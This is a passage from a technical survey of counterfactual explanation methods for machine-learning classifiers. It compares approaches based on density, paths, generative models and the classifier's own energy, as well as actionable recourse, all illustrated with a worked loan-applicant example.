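Laugel and colleagues advise using training cases themselves as counterfactuals until someone finds a better method. The simplest version shows the applicant the most similar past applicant whom the bank approved and who repaid. Suppose she was 29, with an income of 36 and savings of 6, giving her a score of 36 + 12 + 14.5 = 62.5. She was a real applicant, the classifier approves her, and she repaid her loan, so the usual doubts about whether a counterfactual is realistic do not arise.

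The total change from the refused applicant is 12, compared with 4.75 for the closest counterfactual. Part of this change is unnecessary, since a 25-year-old with the same income and savings would score 60.5. The method also shows one customer's file to another, which a bank may have no right to do.

These faults make the nearest real case more useful as a baseline than as an explanation. A more elaborate method should give a smaller or clearer change without losing the support of real cases. Brughmans and colleagues' NICE, for instance, starts from the nearest real case and copies only some of its values into the case being explained.

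### A minimum density

Artelt and Hammer (2020), in *Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations*, ask for more than one supporting case. They keep the search for the smallest change but allow it only where the desired class is common enough:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ and p(x′) ≥ δ

In this formula, p is the estimated density of the desired class and δ is the lowest density that counts as plausible. The condition is strict, unlike a penalty for moving away from the data.

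Searching for a counterfactual in a high-density region can be computationally difficult. A common way to estimate density is to place a small bump on every training case and add the bumps together. The region where the total exceeds δ may have holes or split into separate pieces, so a search inside it can get stuck at a local minimum. Convex regions, which contain the straight line between any two of their points, avoid this problem because any local minimum in them is also the overall minimum for the usual distance measures.

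Artelt and Hammer reach convex regions in two steps. They first describe the data with a Gaussian mixture, made of a small number m of bell-shaped clouds, each with a centre μ, a spread Σ and a share π of the data. The mixture's density is the sum of the clouds' densities, each multiplied by its share. They then replace this sum with its largest term. The largest term never exceeds the sum, so any point that passes the density threshold under the approximation also passes it under the full mixture. The largest term is also at least the sum divided by m, which limits how much the approximation can underestimate the density.

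After taking logarithms, the condition for a single cloud becomes

(x′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x′ − μ) ≤ r

where r depends on δ and on the cloud's share and spread. The left-hand side is a squared distance from the centre, measured relative to the spread of the cloud in each direction, so the permitted region is a solid ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The method finds the closest counterfactual in each ellipse and keeps the closest of these. The class condition must also be convex, or split into convex pieces, which is possible for linear models and decision trees but not for neural networks in general.

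For the loan applicant, suppose that the good borrowers of about her age form one cloud, centred on an income of 38 and savings of 6, with standard deviations of 4 and 1 and no correlation. If δ is the median density of those borrowers, the condition is

(income − 38)² / 16 + (savings − 6)² ≤ 1.39

The counterfactual with an income of 30 and savings of 8.75 gives 11.6 and fails. The one with an income of 35 and savings of 6.25 gives 0.6 and passes. With age held at 25, the closest counterfactual that passes has an income of about 34.1 and savings of 6.7, a total change of 6.8. It lies where the bank's decision boundary meets the edge of the ellipse.

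Artelt and Hammer tested the constraint on five datasets with two classifiers, softmax regression (a linear model) and a decision tree. They set δ to the median density of the training cases in the desired class, and measured the results with the bump method instead of the mixture. The constraint raised both density and distance in all ten combinations of dataset and classifier. With softmax regression on iris, the median log-density rose from −34.55 to −0.75 and the median distance from 1.80 to 4.06. On the house prices, the distance nearly doubled, but the log-density rose only from −39.51 to −38.12. On handwritten digits, most counterfactuals looked like the requested digit when found with the constraint, and like the original digit when found without it. Artelt and Hammer warn that inspecting samples can't replace a user study.

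Artelt and Hammer also prove that if the classifier assigns the desired class to the nearest point to x where that class has a density of at least δ, then that point is the counterfactual and the class condition has no effect. Every classifier that gets this point right therefore produces the same counterfactual, and their two classifiers did produce almost identical digits. This raises a question about what such counterfactuals explain, but Artelt and Hammer see the result as a practical advantage because it lets them drop the class condition and solve an easier problem.

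This kind of counterfactual is less useful to an applicant who wants to know how this bank decides. It describes good borrowers rather than the bank's rule, so two banks with different rules could give her the same explanation. This is an extreme case of Altmeyer and colleagues' concern that a second model can obscure what the classifier has learned. The counterfactual can still be good advice, since it shows her what reliable borrowers look like and the bank would approve an applicant who matched it.

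### A path through the data

A density threshold applies only to the end point. Poyiadzi and colleagues' method, FACE, also takes into account how the person would get there. They illustrate why this matters with a diagram of four possible counterfactuals for one refused case. Point A is the closest in a straight line, but it lies where there are hardly any data. Point B is further from the decision boundary, so the classifier is more confident about it, but it also lies in an empty area. Points C and D both lie among many real cases and well inside the desired class. C is closer to the original case, but there is a sparse gap between the two, whereas an unbroken band of data connects the original to D. Poyiadzi and colleagues argue that D is best, because the dense path indicates that the person could feasibly reach it.

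To put this into practice, they give each path γ a length that depends on the density p along it:

length = ∫ w(p(γ(t))) |γ′(t)| dt

The weight w is large where the density is low, so a short stretch through an empty area can add more to a path's weighted length than a long stretch through a crowded area. In the experiments on artificial data, w is the negative logarithm of the density. A stretch of length 1 then adds about 0.7 where the density is 0.5 and about 4.6 where it is 0.01, so a detour six times as long through the denser area would still add slightly less.

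Comparing all possible paths is impossible, so FACE considers only those that step from one training case to another. It treats each training case as a node in a graph and links pairs that are at most ε apart. It scores each link by multiplying the distance between the two cases by the weight at their midpoint. Two other versions infer density from the distances between neighbouring cases instead of estimating it directly.

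The user can then remove links that represent forbidden changes. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest that an organisation could store a general graph without links between people of different sex, and that each person could remove further links. Someone unwilling to divorce, for example, could exclude every step from married to divorced. They call knowledge of such restrictions essential for a useful counterfactual, so even in their account density alone is not enough.

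The possible end points are training cases that meet a minimum density and that the classifier assigns to the desired class with sufficient confidence. FACE uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths through a network, to find a path from the person to each of these cases. It returns the case with the shortest path, and the cases along that path are the intermediate stages. In the loan example, the applicant might see a past applicant with an income of 32 and savings of 5, then one with 34 and 6, and finally one whom the bank approved.

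Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate the method but do not test whether anyone could follow its paths. They tried three settings for each version of the graph on an artificial dataset with two features. In the version that links nearest neighbours, two neighbours and a limit of 0.25 gave no counterfactual, four neighbours and 0.35 gave a good one, and ten neighbours and 0.80 gave a bad one. They recommend starting with strict settings and relaxing them until a counterfactual appears. That would have worked here, but they could judge the results from a plot, which is not possible with twenty features.

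Their other illustration uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. FACE found paths from two images of a zero to an eight, and the images along the way changed smoothly. But a written zero does not turn into an eight, so the example cannot show that a path is feasible. Poyiadzi and colleagues leave for future work a test of how well the suggested changes match those that actually occur in data that change over time.

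### Whether other people's records make a route

The claim that a person can move between two profiles because real cases fill the space between them therefore rests only on argument. Later authors describe it cautiously. Valero-Leal, Larrañaga and Bielza, in *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), call it the hypothesis on which FACE is based. Artelt and Hammer, in *Convex optimization for actionable & plausible counterfactual explanations* (2021), write that FACE assumes a move from one case to a nearby one is always feasible.

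The argument has some merit. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the example of low-skilled mortgage applicants who are told to double their salaries, which may be hard unless they first improve their skills. If people usually gain skills before their pay rises, then at any moment some of them will have the skills without the higher pay. Their records are intermediate points between low skills with low pay and high skills with high pay, and a method that follows dense data may find a path through them. If the data contain no intermediate cases at all, there is reason to suspect that few people make the change gradually.

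But a snapshot of a population doesn't show how people reached their current circumstances. Suppose the bank's files contain applicants at every income from 30 to 40. Those with lower incomes may be care workers and those with higher incomes electricians, with nobody having ever moved between the two groups. If the data omit occupation, the chain of applicants looks unbroken. If occupation is included, the graph may show a gap, but the gap would reflect differences between the groups rather than any attempt to move between them.

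The inference also fails in the opposite direction, because an easy change can cross a region with no data. An applicant who sells her car may go from savings of 4 to 8.75 in a day, even if no one in the data has savings near 6. FACE would treat that gap as an obstacle. A promotion or a new qualification can also change several features at once, with no intermediate stage.

FACE also gives a link the same weight in both directions by default, so it treats gaining £2,000 of savings as being as easy as losing it. A user can add a rule that forbids a step in one direction, or supply a different weight function, but the information needed to do so has to come from outside the data. Without it, FACE may recommend a path to higher savings that is made up of people whose savings were falling.

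*Counterfactual Explanations via Locally-guided Sequential Algorithmic Recourse* (Small, Clark and colleagues, 2023) applies LocalFACE, a variant of FACE, to a classifier that predicts whether patients are ready to leave intensive care. Many bodily measurements change gradually, so intermediate cases are more informative here than in loan applications. The data also include measurements from earlier in patients' stays, which could show how particular people recovered. But the method links records by their position and density, ignoring their order in time, and its links have no direction. A path towards discharge could therefore pass through the records of patients who were getting worse. Small and colleagues propose the method as support for clinicians, who might notice such a path, and add constraints on sex, age and length of stay.

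The problem remains even with better ways of finding paths. Valero-Leal and colleagues estimate the density from the training data and then search the whole feature space, so a path no longer has to step from one real record to another. This avoids showing people's records to others. On 15 artificial datasets, they report more actionable counterfactuals than FACE finds. However, they measure actionability by the density-weighted length of the path, so the result shows that their search is better at finding short paths through dense regions, but not that people could follow those paths.

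In their later paper, Artelt and Hammer instead estimate from the data which features vary together, so that an action on one feature also changes others. They note that correlation need not reflect cause and that their model ignores the order of changes. Evidence that a path is feasible would have to come from following the same people over time, or from knowing what causes each feature to change.

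### Rare but real profiles

Using density as a test of realism also counts against unusual people. Artelt and Hammer set the threshold δ at the median density of the training cases in the desired class, so about half of those cases would not count as plausible counterfactuals, even though all of them are real. A user can lower δ, but any threshold above the lowest density among the real cases still excludes at least one of them.

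A retired applicant who lives on her savings, for example, has a low income and a large amount in the bank, a combination few borrowers share. If she is refused, a method that favours dense regions may return a counterfactual with a higher income, because most successful borrowers have earnings. She could more easily move more savings into the account that the bank counts. Raising her income would make her more like the typical borrower and less like the successful borrowers she already resembles most.

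The data may also be sparse because of past decisions. A bank learns who repays only from the people it lent to. If it seldom lent to self-employed people, it has few records of self-employed borrowers who repaid, and the estimated density of good borrowers among the self-employed will be low. Counterfactuals restricted to dense regions then repeat the pattern of the bank's earlier lending, even if the current classifier would approve a self-employed applicant. Someone who wants to contest a decision would not learn from them that such approvals are possible.

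In FACE, a rare profile can be a problem at the start of the path as well as at the end. Small and colleagues point out that the limit on step length leaves people in sparse regions unconnected to the graph, so FACE cannot generate a counterfactual for them. A smaller limit keeps the path closer to the data but excludes more people, and they note that this affects any underrepresented population. LocalFACE builds its graph without a distance limit and instead requires a minimum density along each step, which people in sparse regions may also struggle to meet.

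Laugel and colleagues' measure P is less strict about counterfactuals that resemble unusual people. It compares the counterfactual's distance from its nearest real case with that case's distance from its own nearest neighbour, so a larger gap is acceptable where real cases are far apart. They argue that one similar real case should be enough to guarantee plausibility, so one retired borrower who repaid would make a similar counterfactual plausible. The clerk's typing error would pass in the same way, because a rare borrower and a faulty record look alike in the figures, and someone has to check the file to tell them apart.

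## Whether realism should come from a generative model or from the classifier

Nearest neighbours and density thresholds work best when each case has only a few features. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and two images of the same digit can differ in most of them. Many researchers therefore keep counterfactuals realistic with a generative model, which learns the distribution of the data well enough to produce new cases. The result then depends on both the classifier and the generative model. Because the generative model can hide the classifier's faults, Altmeyer and colleagues want any realism to come from the classifier.

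### Autoencoders and prototypes

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses a case into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder produces an approximate copy of the case from that code. Because the autoencoder is trained only on real cases, it usually copies them well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference between a case and its copy, called the reconstruction error, therefore indicates how unusual the case is.

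Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, search for the counterfactual that minimises

c·L_pred + β·L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto

The prediction term L_pred is the probability of the original class minus the highest probability of any other class. It falls as another class overtakes the original, but stops falling once the lead reaches a set size. L₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and L₂ the sum of their squares. Together they form the elastic net penalty, which keeps the changes few and small. L_AE is the squared reconstruction error times a weight.

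L_proto is the weighted squared distance between the counterfactual's code and a prototype of the new class. To build the prototypes, Van Looveren and Klaise label a sample of training cases with the classifier and encode them. For each class, they average the codes of the few cases closest to the original. The search then moves toward the nearest prototype outside the original class.

They use the example of a house valued below £500,000 to explain why a prototype is needed. Adding only bedrooms may push the predicted value above £500,000. The altered house still resembles houses in general, so an autoencoder trained on all houses may reconstruct it well. But it has less floor space than a typical house above that value, so the prototype term penalises it.

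On MNIST, Van Looveren and Klaise generated 1,500 counterfactuals with each of six versions of the loss. They scored realism by comparing how well an autoencoder trained on the new class and one trained on the original class could rebuild each image. Lower scores mean a closer match to the new class. The average was 1.56 with only the prediction term and the elastic net, 1.36 with the autoencoder term added, and 1.16 with the prototype term added instead. Keeping the prototype term and dropping the prediction term gave the best score, 1.10. In that version the classifier still labels the sample for the prototypes and checks whether the class has changed, but its predictions no longer guide the search.

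They present this mainly as a gain in speed. When a network's internals are not accessible, estimating the prediction term's gradient for one digit takes 1,568 calls to the classifier at every step. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, the versions with prototypes also more often changed related measurements together, such as the mean and largest radius of cell nuclei.

### Searching in a latent space

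A method called REVISE changes the code instead of the features. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, base it on a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder returns a distribution over codes z instead of a single code. *VCNet* (2022) gives the usual training loss:

−E[log p(x | z)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

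The first term penalises poor reconstruction, averaged over the codes that the encoder q proposes for x. The second measures how far those codes depart from a standard bell-shaped distribution p(z). This term packs the codes into one compact region of the latent space (the space of codes), so a point between the codes of two real cases usually decodes to something realistic.

Joshi and colleagues begin with the smallest change that stays above a density threshold. They then replace the threshold with the requirement that the counterfactual be an output of the decoder G:

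minimise ℓ(f(G(z)), 1) + λ·c(x, G(z))

Here ℓ penalises any class other than the desired class 1, and c is the distance from the original case. The method encodes the original case, takes small gradient steps in the latent space, and stops when the classifier assigns the decoded case to class 1. For the loan applicant, a step might raise both income and savings, because the VAE has learned that they rise together. To keep attributes such as gender fixed, Joshi and colleagues propose training the generative model to produce the other features given those attributes.

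A counterfactual can be impossible even when it comes from the decoder. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, a neural network predicted that a credit-card client would default. REVISE returned a most recent bill of about 2,060, which exceeds the largest bill it gave for the past six months, about 1,549. They acknowledge the contradiction and suggest avoiding it by searching the features directly, with explicit constraints. A rival method for linear classifiers made the same kind of error on the same client, raising the most recent payment to 6,010 but leaving the largest payment in six months at 110.

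The decoder also redraws the whole case, so it can alter details that have nothing to do with the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and cites a test in which REVISE found no counterfactual for 22% of MNIST images. *Clarity* (2022) describes its images as generally better and less noisy than those from searches over pixels, though some are still unrealistic.

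### Diffusion and flow matching

VAEs tend to produce blurry images, which is one reason researchers have moved to diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been added to real images. As Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, the usual method adds some noise to the original image, then removes it step by step while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards the desired class. But ordinary classifiers are unreliable on noisy images. One method, DiME, avoids this problem by estimating a clean image at every step, and needs around 1,800 steps for each counterfactual.

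Oueslati and colleagues instead build a classifier into the diffusion model, with a layer of concepts that a user can switch on or off. This makes the classifier and the generator one system, so it matters less which one supplied the realism. But this approach is little help to someone who needs an explanation of a separate classifier already in use.

Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, use conditional flow matching, which moves an image gradually from one class to another. A network v gives the direction and speed of movement at each point and time. Training repeats these steps:

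1. Choose an original class and a desired class, and take a batch of training images that the classifier assigns to each.
2. Pair every image x₀ in the first batch with the most similar image x₁ in the second, using codes from a VAE to judge similarity.
3. Choose a random time t between 0 and 1 and blend the pair: x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁.
4. Train v to predict the difference x₁ − x₀ from the blend, the time and the two classes.
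5. Move the blend a small step in the predicted direction and add a penalty if the classifier does not favour the desired class. The penalty counts for more as t approaches 1.

A blend could have come from many different pairs, so v learns an average direction for images like it. To produce a counterfactual, the method starts from the image being explained and follows v from time 0 to time 1. The tests used 40 small steps, with no separate search for each image.

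The counterfactuals were valid in 99.6% of cases on MNIST and in all cases on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Sevellec and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares features of the generated images with those of real images from the desired class and is lower when they match more closely. On CIFAR-10 the FID was 62.5, against 115.0 for C3LT, an earlier method that combines a VAE with another kind of generative network. A faster version of DiME changed the class in only 16% of cases and needed about 900 times as much computation per image.

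### Sampling from the distribution of good outcomes

For tables of features such as loan records, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026), in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, produce a whole distribution of counterfactuals for each person. They first learn a distribution p⁺ of favourable cases, such as borrowers who repaid, and then shift it towards the person x:

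p̃(x′ | x) ∝ p⁺(x′) · exp(−δ·‖x′ − x‖₁ − ν·‖x′ − x‖₀)

Here ‖x′ − x‖₁ is the total change and ‖x′ − x‖₀ is the number of features changed. The weights δ and ν set how strongly the distribution favours small and sparse changes, respectively. Suppose good borrowers with an income of 38 and savings of 7 are twice as common as those with an income of 35 and savings of 6.25. The first profile differs from the applicant by a total of 11, and the second by 7.25. With δ = 0.5, the shift multiplies the probability of the second profile relative to the first by e^1.875, or about 6.5. Since the second was half as common to begin with, it becomes about 3.3 times as likely as the first.

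Most generative models have no known exact way to sample from the shifted distribution. Sabu and colleagues use a probabilistic circuit, which builds a distribution over all the features from simple distributions over single features. Some nodes multiply the distributions of separate groups of features, and others take weighted averages of distributions. Because the penalty is a sum over features, its exponential is a product with one factor per feature. The method can therefore adjust each single-feature distribution separately, then update the weights in the averages. This gives the shifted distribution exactly, without retraining. The method keeps an immutable attribute fixed by allowing only its present value.

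It then draws up to 10,000 samples and discards those that the classifier rejects or that break known causal rules. It groups the rest and shows one typical member of each group. On three datasets, about 18%, 18% and 71% of the samples passed, and everyone in the tests received at least one counterfactual.

Sabu and colleagues measured realism by the average negative log-likelihood under p⁺, where lower is better. On two lending datasets, German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, their method averaged 19.5 and 9.7, compared with 22.4 and 10.9 for LiCE, which also optimises likelihood. LiCE did better on Adult, a census income dataset, with 12.1 against 14.2. But LiCE's ten suggestions for a person nearly always changed the same set of features, while their method offered two or three different sets on average. The likelihood scores somewhat favour their method because the same circuit computes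 the scores and supplies the method's samples.

### What the generative model can hide

All of these methods require the classifier to assign the counterfactual to the target class. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that this is too weak a test of whether a counterfactual explains the classifier. They took the image of a nine that Wachter and colleagues' method had left almost unchanged and applied two more methods to it, REVISE and one that looks for confident predictions. The network classified all three results as sevens with high confidence, but only REVISE's looked much like a seven. The network's classifications therefore could not show which image best reflected what it had learned.

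Suppose a second bank's model ignores income and age and approves anyone with savings of at least 6. A generative model trained on good borrowers, most of whom earn 35 or more, might suggest an income of 35 and savings of 6.25. The first bank, which has a more sensible rule, would approve the same profile. The change in income has no effect on the second bank's decision, but the applicant would conclude that this bank rewards higher earnings, and an auditor might think its model sound.

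Results from the generative methods support the objection. Van Looveren and Klaise got their most realistic digits when the classifier did not guide the search. Sevellec and colleagues found that the predicted class usually changed early along the path, so most of the movement served to make the change convincing. When they trained without the classifier's penalty, 68.9% of the CIFAR-10 counterfactuals were still valid. The classifier still had some influence on that result, because it had sorted the training images.

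If the applicant only wants the loan, this objection needn't concern her, though she may do more than she has to, since the second bank would have approved her with an extra £2,000 of savings. The objection matters most to someone trying to understand the model or decide whether to trust it.

### Realism from the classifier

Altmeyer and colleagues propose an alternative, ECCCo, which looks for cases that are typical of the desired class as the classifier represents it. It uses the classifier's logits, the raw scores for each class before the network turns them into probabilities. They define a case's energy for a class as the negative of its logit for that class. If we take low energy to mean high probability, any classifier that produces logits implies a distribution of cases for each class.

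They draw samples from that distribution by starting at a random point and repeating the step

x_{j+1} = x_j − (ε²/2)·∇E(x_j | y′) + ε·r_j

The gradient term moves the point towards lower energy for the desired class y′, and the random noise r_j keeps the samples from all settling in the same place. The point reached after 500 steps is one sample. Unfaithfulness is a counterfactual's average distance from these samples, and implausibility is its average distance from real training cases of the desired class.

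ECCCo itself does not need the samples during its search. It minimises

L_clf + λ₁·cost(x′) + λ₂·E(x′ | y′) + λ₃·Ω(x′)

The first two terms favour the desired class and a small change, as in Wachter and colleagues' method, and the third favours low energy. The last term, Ω, penalises uncertainty, which Altmeyer and colleagues measure with conformal prediction. This technique uses held-out cases to set the probability a class needs to count as a reasonable answer. For example, if the classifier gave the true class a probability of at least 0.3 in 90% of those cases, the threshold can be set at 0.3. A new case with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 then has two reasonable answers, so Ω penalises it, whereas a case with 0.9 and 0.1 has only one.

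They tested the method on eight datasets. The table shows results on Californian housing data for two classifiers, each of which averages several networks. One uses ordinary networks, and the other uses joint energy models, which are also trained to generate realistic cases. The ECCCo+ variant searches in a simplified space made from the main directions of variation in the data.

| Method | Ordinary networks: unfaithfulness | Ordinary networks: implausibility | Joint energy models: unfaithfulness | Joint energy models: implausibility |
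|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Wachter and colleagues | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were almost equally realistic for both classifiers, so their realism doesn't indicate which classifier represents the data better. ECCCo's were much more realistic for the joint energy models. This difference is the best evidence for Altmeyer and colleagues' view.

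The faithfulness results are less impressive. With ordinary networks, every method's counterfactuals lie about 4 units from the classifier's own samples, and ECCCo's are only 7% closer than REVISE's. With joint energy models, the two methods do equally well. On MNIST, ECCCo scored 0.243 and REVISE 0.248 with a simple network, and both scored 0.248 with a better one. The measure also favors ECCCo, which lowers the same energy that guides the samples.

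Whether an ordinary classifier implies a meaningful distribution is also debatable. Its predictions depend only on the differences between its logits, so adding the same amount to every logit for one input changes the energy there without changing the prediction. Two networks that make identical predictions on every input can therefore imply different distributions, and a counterfactual can be faithful to one but not the other. Joint energy models are less open to this doubt because their training ties energy to the data.

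A related difficulty arises with the first bank's linear rule. If its points total is the logit for approval, another £1,000 of savings always lowers the energy by 2. Whenever λ₂ is more than half of λ₁, the drop in energy outweighs the penalty for the change, and the search raises savings indefinitely. Altmeyer and colleagues report that ECCCo sometimes overshoots in this way unless they restrain it. They also note that their measure needs the classifier's gradients, so it doesn't work with decision trees.

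### Changing the classifier

If a faithful counterfactual is unrealistic because the classifier has learned the wrong things, the remedy is to change the classifier. *Counterfactual Training*, whose lead author is also Altmeyer, trains the classifier with its own counterfactuals, using them in three terms added to the usual classification loss.

One term is E(x⁺ | y′) − E(x′ | y′), where x⁺ is a real case of the desired class and x′ is a finished counterfactual. Minimising it lowers the energy of real cases and raises that of counterfactuals, until the two resemble each other and the effects cancel out. Another term uses counterfactuals from early in the search, before any feature has changed by more than a small amount. These keep their original label, and the term penalises the network for classifying them differently. The last term keeps the energies from growing too large.

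The table compares networks trained this way with ordinary ones. Positive percentages are improvements. Cost is the distance to a valid counterfactual when selected features, such as age, are held fixed. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The first four datasets are artificial.

| Data | Fall in implausibility | Fall in cost | Valid counterfactuals: ordinary → new |
|---|---|---|---|
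| Circles | 58.9%* | 43.0%* | 51% → 100% |
| Separate clusters | 26.3%* | 16.4%* | 100% → 100% |
| Moons | 19.6%* | 5.2%* | 100% → 100% |
| Overlapping clusters | −1.9% | 40.9%* | 98% → 86% |
| Californian housing | 10.7%* | 44.2%* | 100% → 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10.7%* | 66.0%* | 100% → 94% |
| Credit-card default | 10.1%* | −18.2%* | 100% → 72% |
| MNIST | 6.4%* | −35.1%* | 100% → 100% |
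| Adult | 0.2% | 4.0% | 99% → 68% |

The gains on real data are modest. Adult shows no significant change because, according to the paper, its many categorical features make it hard to generate enough valid counterfactuals during training. A second measure, which compares whole distributions instead of average distances, shows a 34% improvement on Adult but is too noisy to be informative on MNIST. The first two columns also cover only valid counterfactuals, so part of the apparent gain on credit-card default, where more than a quarter of the searches failed after the new training, could come from losing the harder cases. Longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals, according to the paper.

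ECCCo generated the training counterfactuals for these results. With REVISE, the improvements were usually smaller and implausibility was more likely to rise. That fits the objection to generative models, because the classifier has less to learn from a counterfactual that the VAE has already made realistic.

The training can also make a classifier depend less on features that people cannot change. When it compares a counterfactual with a real case, it sets any immutable feature to the same value in both, so differences in that feature carry no penalty. The paper proves that this lowers the classifier's sensitivity to the feature, relative to the others, under the following assumptions:

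- The classifier is linear, with a softmax function that turns its scores into probabilities.
- The cases in each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
- All classes have the same spread, and the features are uncorrelated within each class.
- At least one of the other features can change and helps to tell the classes apart.

Loan data would break the third condition if older borrowers in the same class tend to have larger savings. The networks in the experiments were not linear either, and their results were mixed. On credit-card default, the measured sensitivity to age fell from 0.20 to zero, but reaching a counterfactual without changing age required larger changes to the other features. On Give Me Some Credit, sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71, but the required changes shrank by two thirds. The paper suggests that the larger changes on credit-card default come from the demand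 for greater realism. It also warns that a changeable feature can stand in for a protected one, as how long someone has held an account might for age.

Only the bank can use this remedy, and it changes the decisions as well as the explanations. An applicant who was refused under the old model still needs an explanation of that model.

### Telling a good classifier from a flawed one

The two sides are closer than their methods suggest. Altmeyer and colleagues accept that REVISE can be faithful when the classifier has learned a realistic picture of the data, as REVISE was with the joint energy models. Their own ECCCo+ takes some of its realism from the data. They also accept that realistic and faithful counterfactuals both tend to lie further from the original. The quality of the classifier can also affect the results of a generative method. When Sevellec and colleagues used a classifier trained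 to resist adversarial attacks, the FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 62.5 to 55.7, although only 83.5% of the counterfactuals were valid.

Sevellec and colleagues also tested a deliberately damaged classifier. They left out a step that rescales the images before they enter the network, which cut its accuracy from 94.8% to 86.3%. All the counterfactuals were still valid, and the FID was 64.0. They count this as a strength because the method does not need an accurate classifier, but it is a weakness for an auditor, because the scores are nearly the same for the damaged classifier and the sound one. The test is inconclusive, though. FID is an average over many images and could miss differences between individual counterfactuals, and nobody knew what the damaged network was relying on, so there was no known fault to look for in the counterfactuals.

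In a better comparison, the experimenters would plant a fault. They could train one network on ordinary digits and another on the same digits with a small grey square in the corner of every seven. After confirming that the second network relied on the square, they would use each method to turn the same nines into sevens for both networks. A faithful method should add the square only for the flawed network. A generative model trained on clean digits would be unlikely to draw the square, and one trained on the marked digits would probably draw it for both networks. ECCCo would fail too if it covered both sets of images with similar noise. To score the methods, the experimenters could ask people to work out from the counterfactuals alone which network was flawed.

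With loan data, a simpler check can reveal some of what a generative model obscures. The suggested profile has an income of 35 and savings of 6.25. If we put the income back to 30, the first bank refuses the applicant but the second still approves her, which shows that the second bank's model did not require the higher income.

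## The view that a counterfactual should ask only for changes a person can make

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to do next, and she cannot learn this from the realistic counterfactual with an age of 44. If a different bank preferred younger borrowers, advice to be a year younger would be just as useless, even though the change is small. Authors who put actionability first therefore rule out such counterfactuals before comparing the rest on distance or realism.

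Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, developed this view for classifiers that add up weighted features. They argue that lenders and employers should check whether the people they refuse have recourse. An applicant without it will be refused for as long as the bank keeps its model, and she has no influence over a decision that affects her livelihood. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) reject the view in *Explanation Hacking*, but they report a moral argument for it by Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano. The argument is that people make plans that span years, and to carry them out they need to know how their actions will affect later decisions.

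### The action set

An action a is a list of changes, one for each feature, that takes a person from profile x to profile x + a. The action set A(x) contains all the actions available to someone with profile x, including doing nothing. It depends on x because the changes a person can make depend on their current features. For example, someone without a doctorate can earn one, but someone who has one cannot lose it.

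Most of the rules below come from Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*. The subscripts name the features.

| Kind of rule | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable | Birthplace stays the same | a = 0 |
| One-way | A person can gain a degree but not lose it | a ≥ 0 |
| Bounds | Income can rise by at most £6,000 | 0 ≤ a ≤ 6 |
| Whole numbers | A person has between 0 and 10 accounts | x + a is one of 0, 1, …, 10 |
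| Exclusive categories | A person is either married or single | The two new values, each 0 or 1, add up to 1 |
| Logical link | Someone without a job works no hours | If employed = 0, then hours = 0 |
| Shared time | Two more years of account history make a person at least two years older | a_history ≤ a_age |

Rules that link features are harder to enforce, because the search can no longer adjust each feature separately. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) presents a method that lets experts write such rules or learns them from data. One example is that a man cannot be pregnant. But the method only penalises broken rules, so a counterfactual that does well on other criteria can still break one.

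Some features can change even though a person cannot change them directly. Verma and colleagues give the example of a credit score, which changes only as a result of other things, such as the amount a person borrows. Handling these features properly requires knowing what causes them to change.

### Finding the cheapest permitted action

Ustun and colleagues look for the action that solves

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

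This is Budde and colleagues' recourse problem without the condition that the resulting profile be plausible. For a linear classifier, Ustun and colleagues turn it into an integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers:

1. For each feature the person can change, list the permitted changes on a grid, including no change.
2. Calculate the cost of each change in advance.
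3. Give each change a variable that equals 1 if the solution uses it and 0 if not, and require exactly one choice per feature.
4. Require the chosen changes to add at least the missing points to the score.
5. Have a solver find the cheapest combination or prove that none exists.

The solver took less than a tenth of a second per person in tests. Its ability to prove that no action exists matters because many other search methods can fail to find an action even when one exists.

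They measure cost in percentiles, so that the units of a feature make no difference. If Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population whose value of feature j is at most v, one of their costs is

cost(a; x) = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Suppose that each extra £1,000 moves the loan applicant up 3 percentiles in income or 8 percentiles in savings. The bank fixes her age at 25 and lists changes in steps of £500. She is 9.5 points short, so the programme requires

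a_income + 2 × a_savings ≥ 9.5

The solution with the lowest objective value raises her income by £5,500 and her savings by £2,000. That value is 0.165, because the larger of the two shifts is 16.5 percentiles. Raising income alone would give 0.285, and raising savings alone would give 0.40. The new profile, with an income of 35.5 and savings of 6, resembles the bank's past cases, but the programme did not require this.

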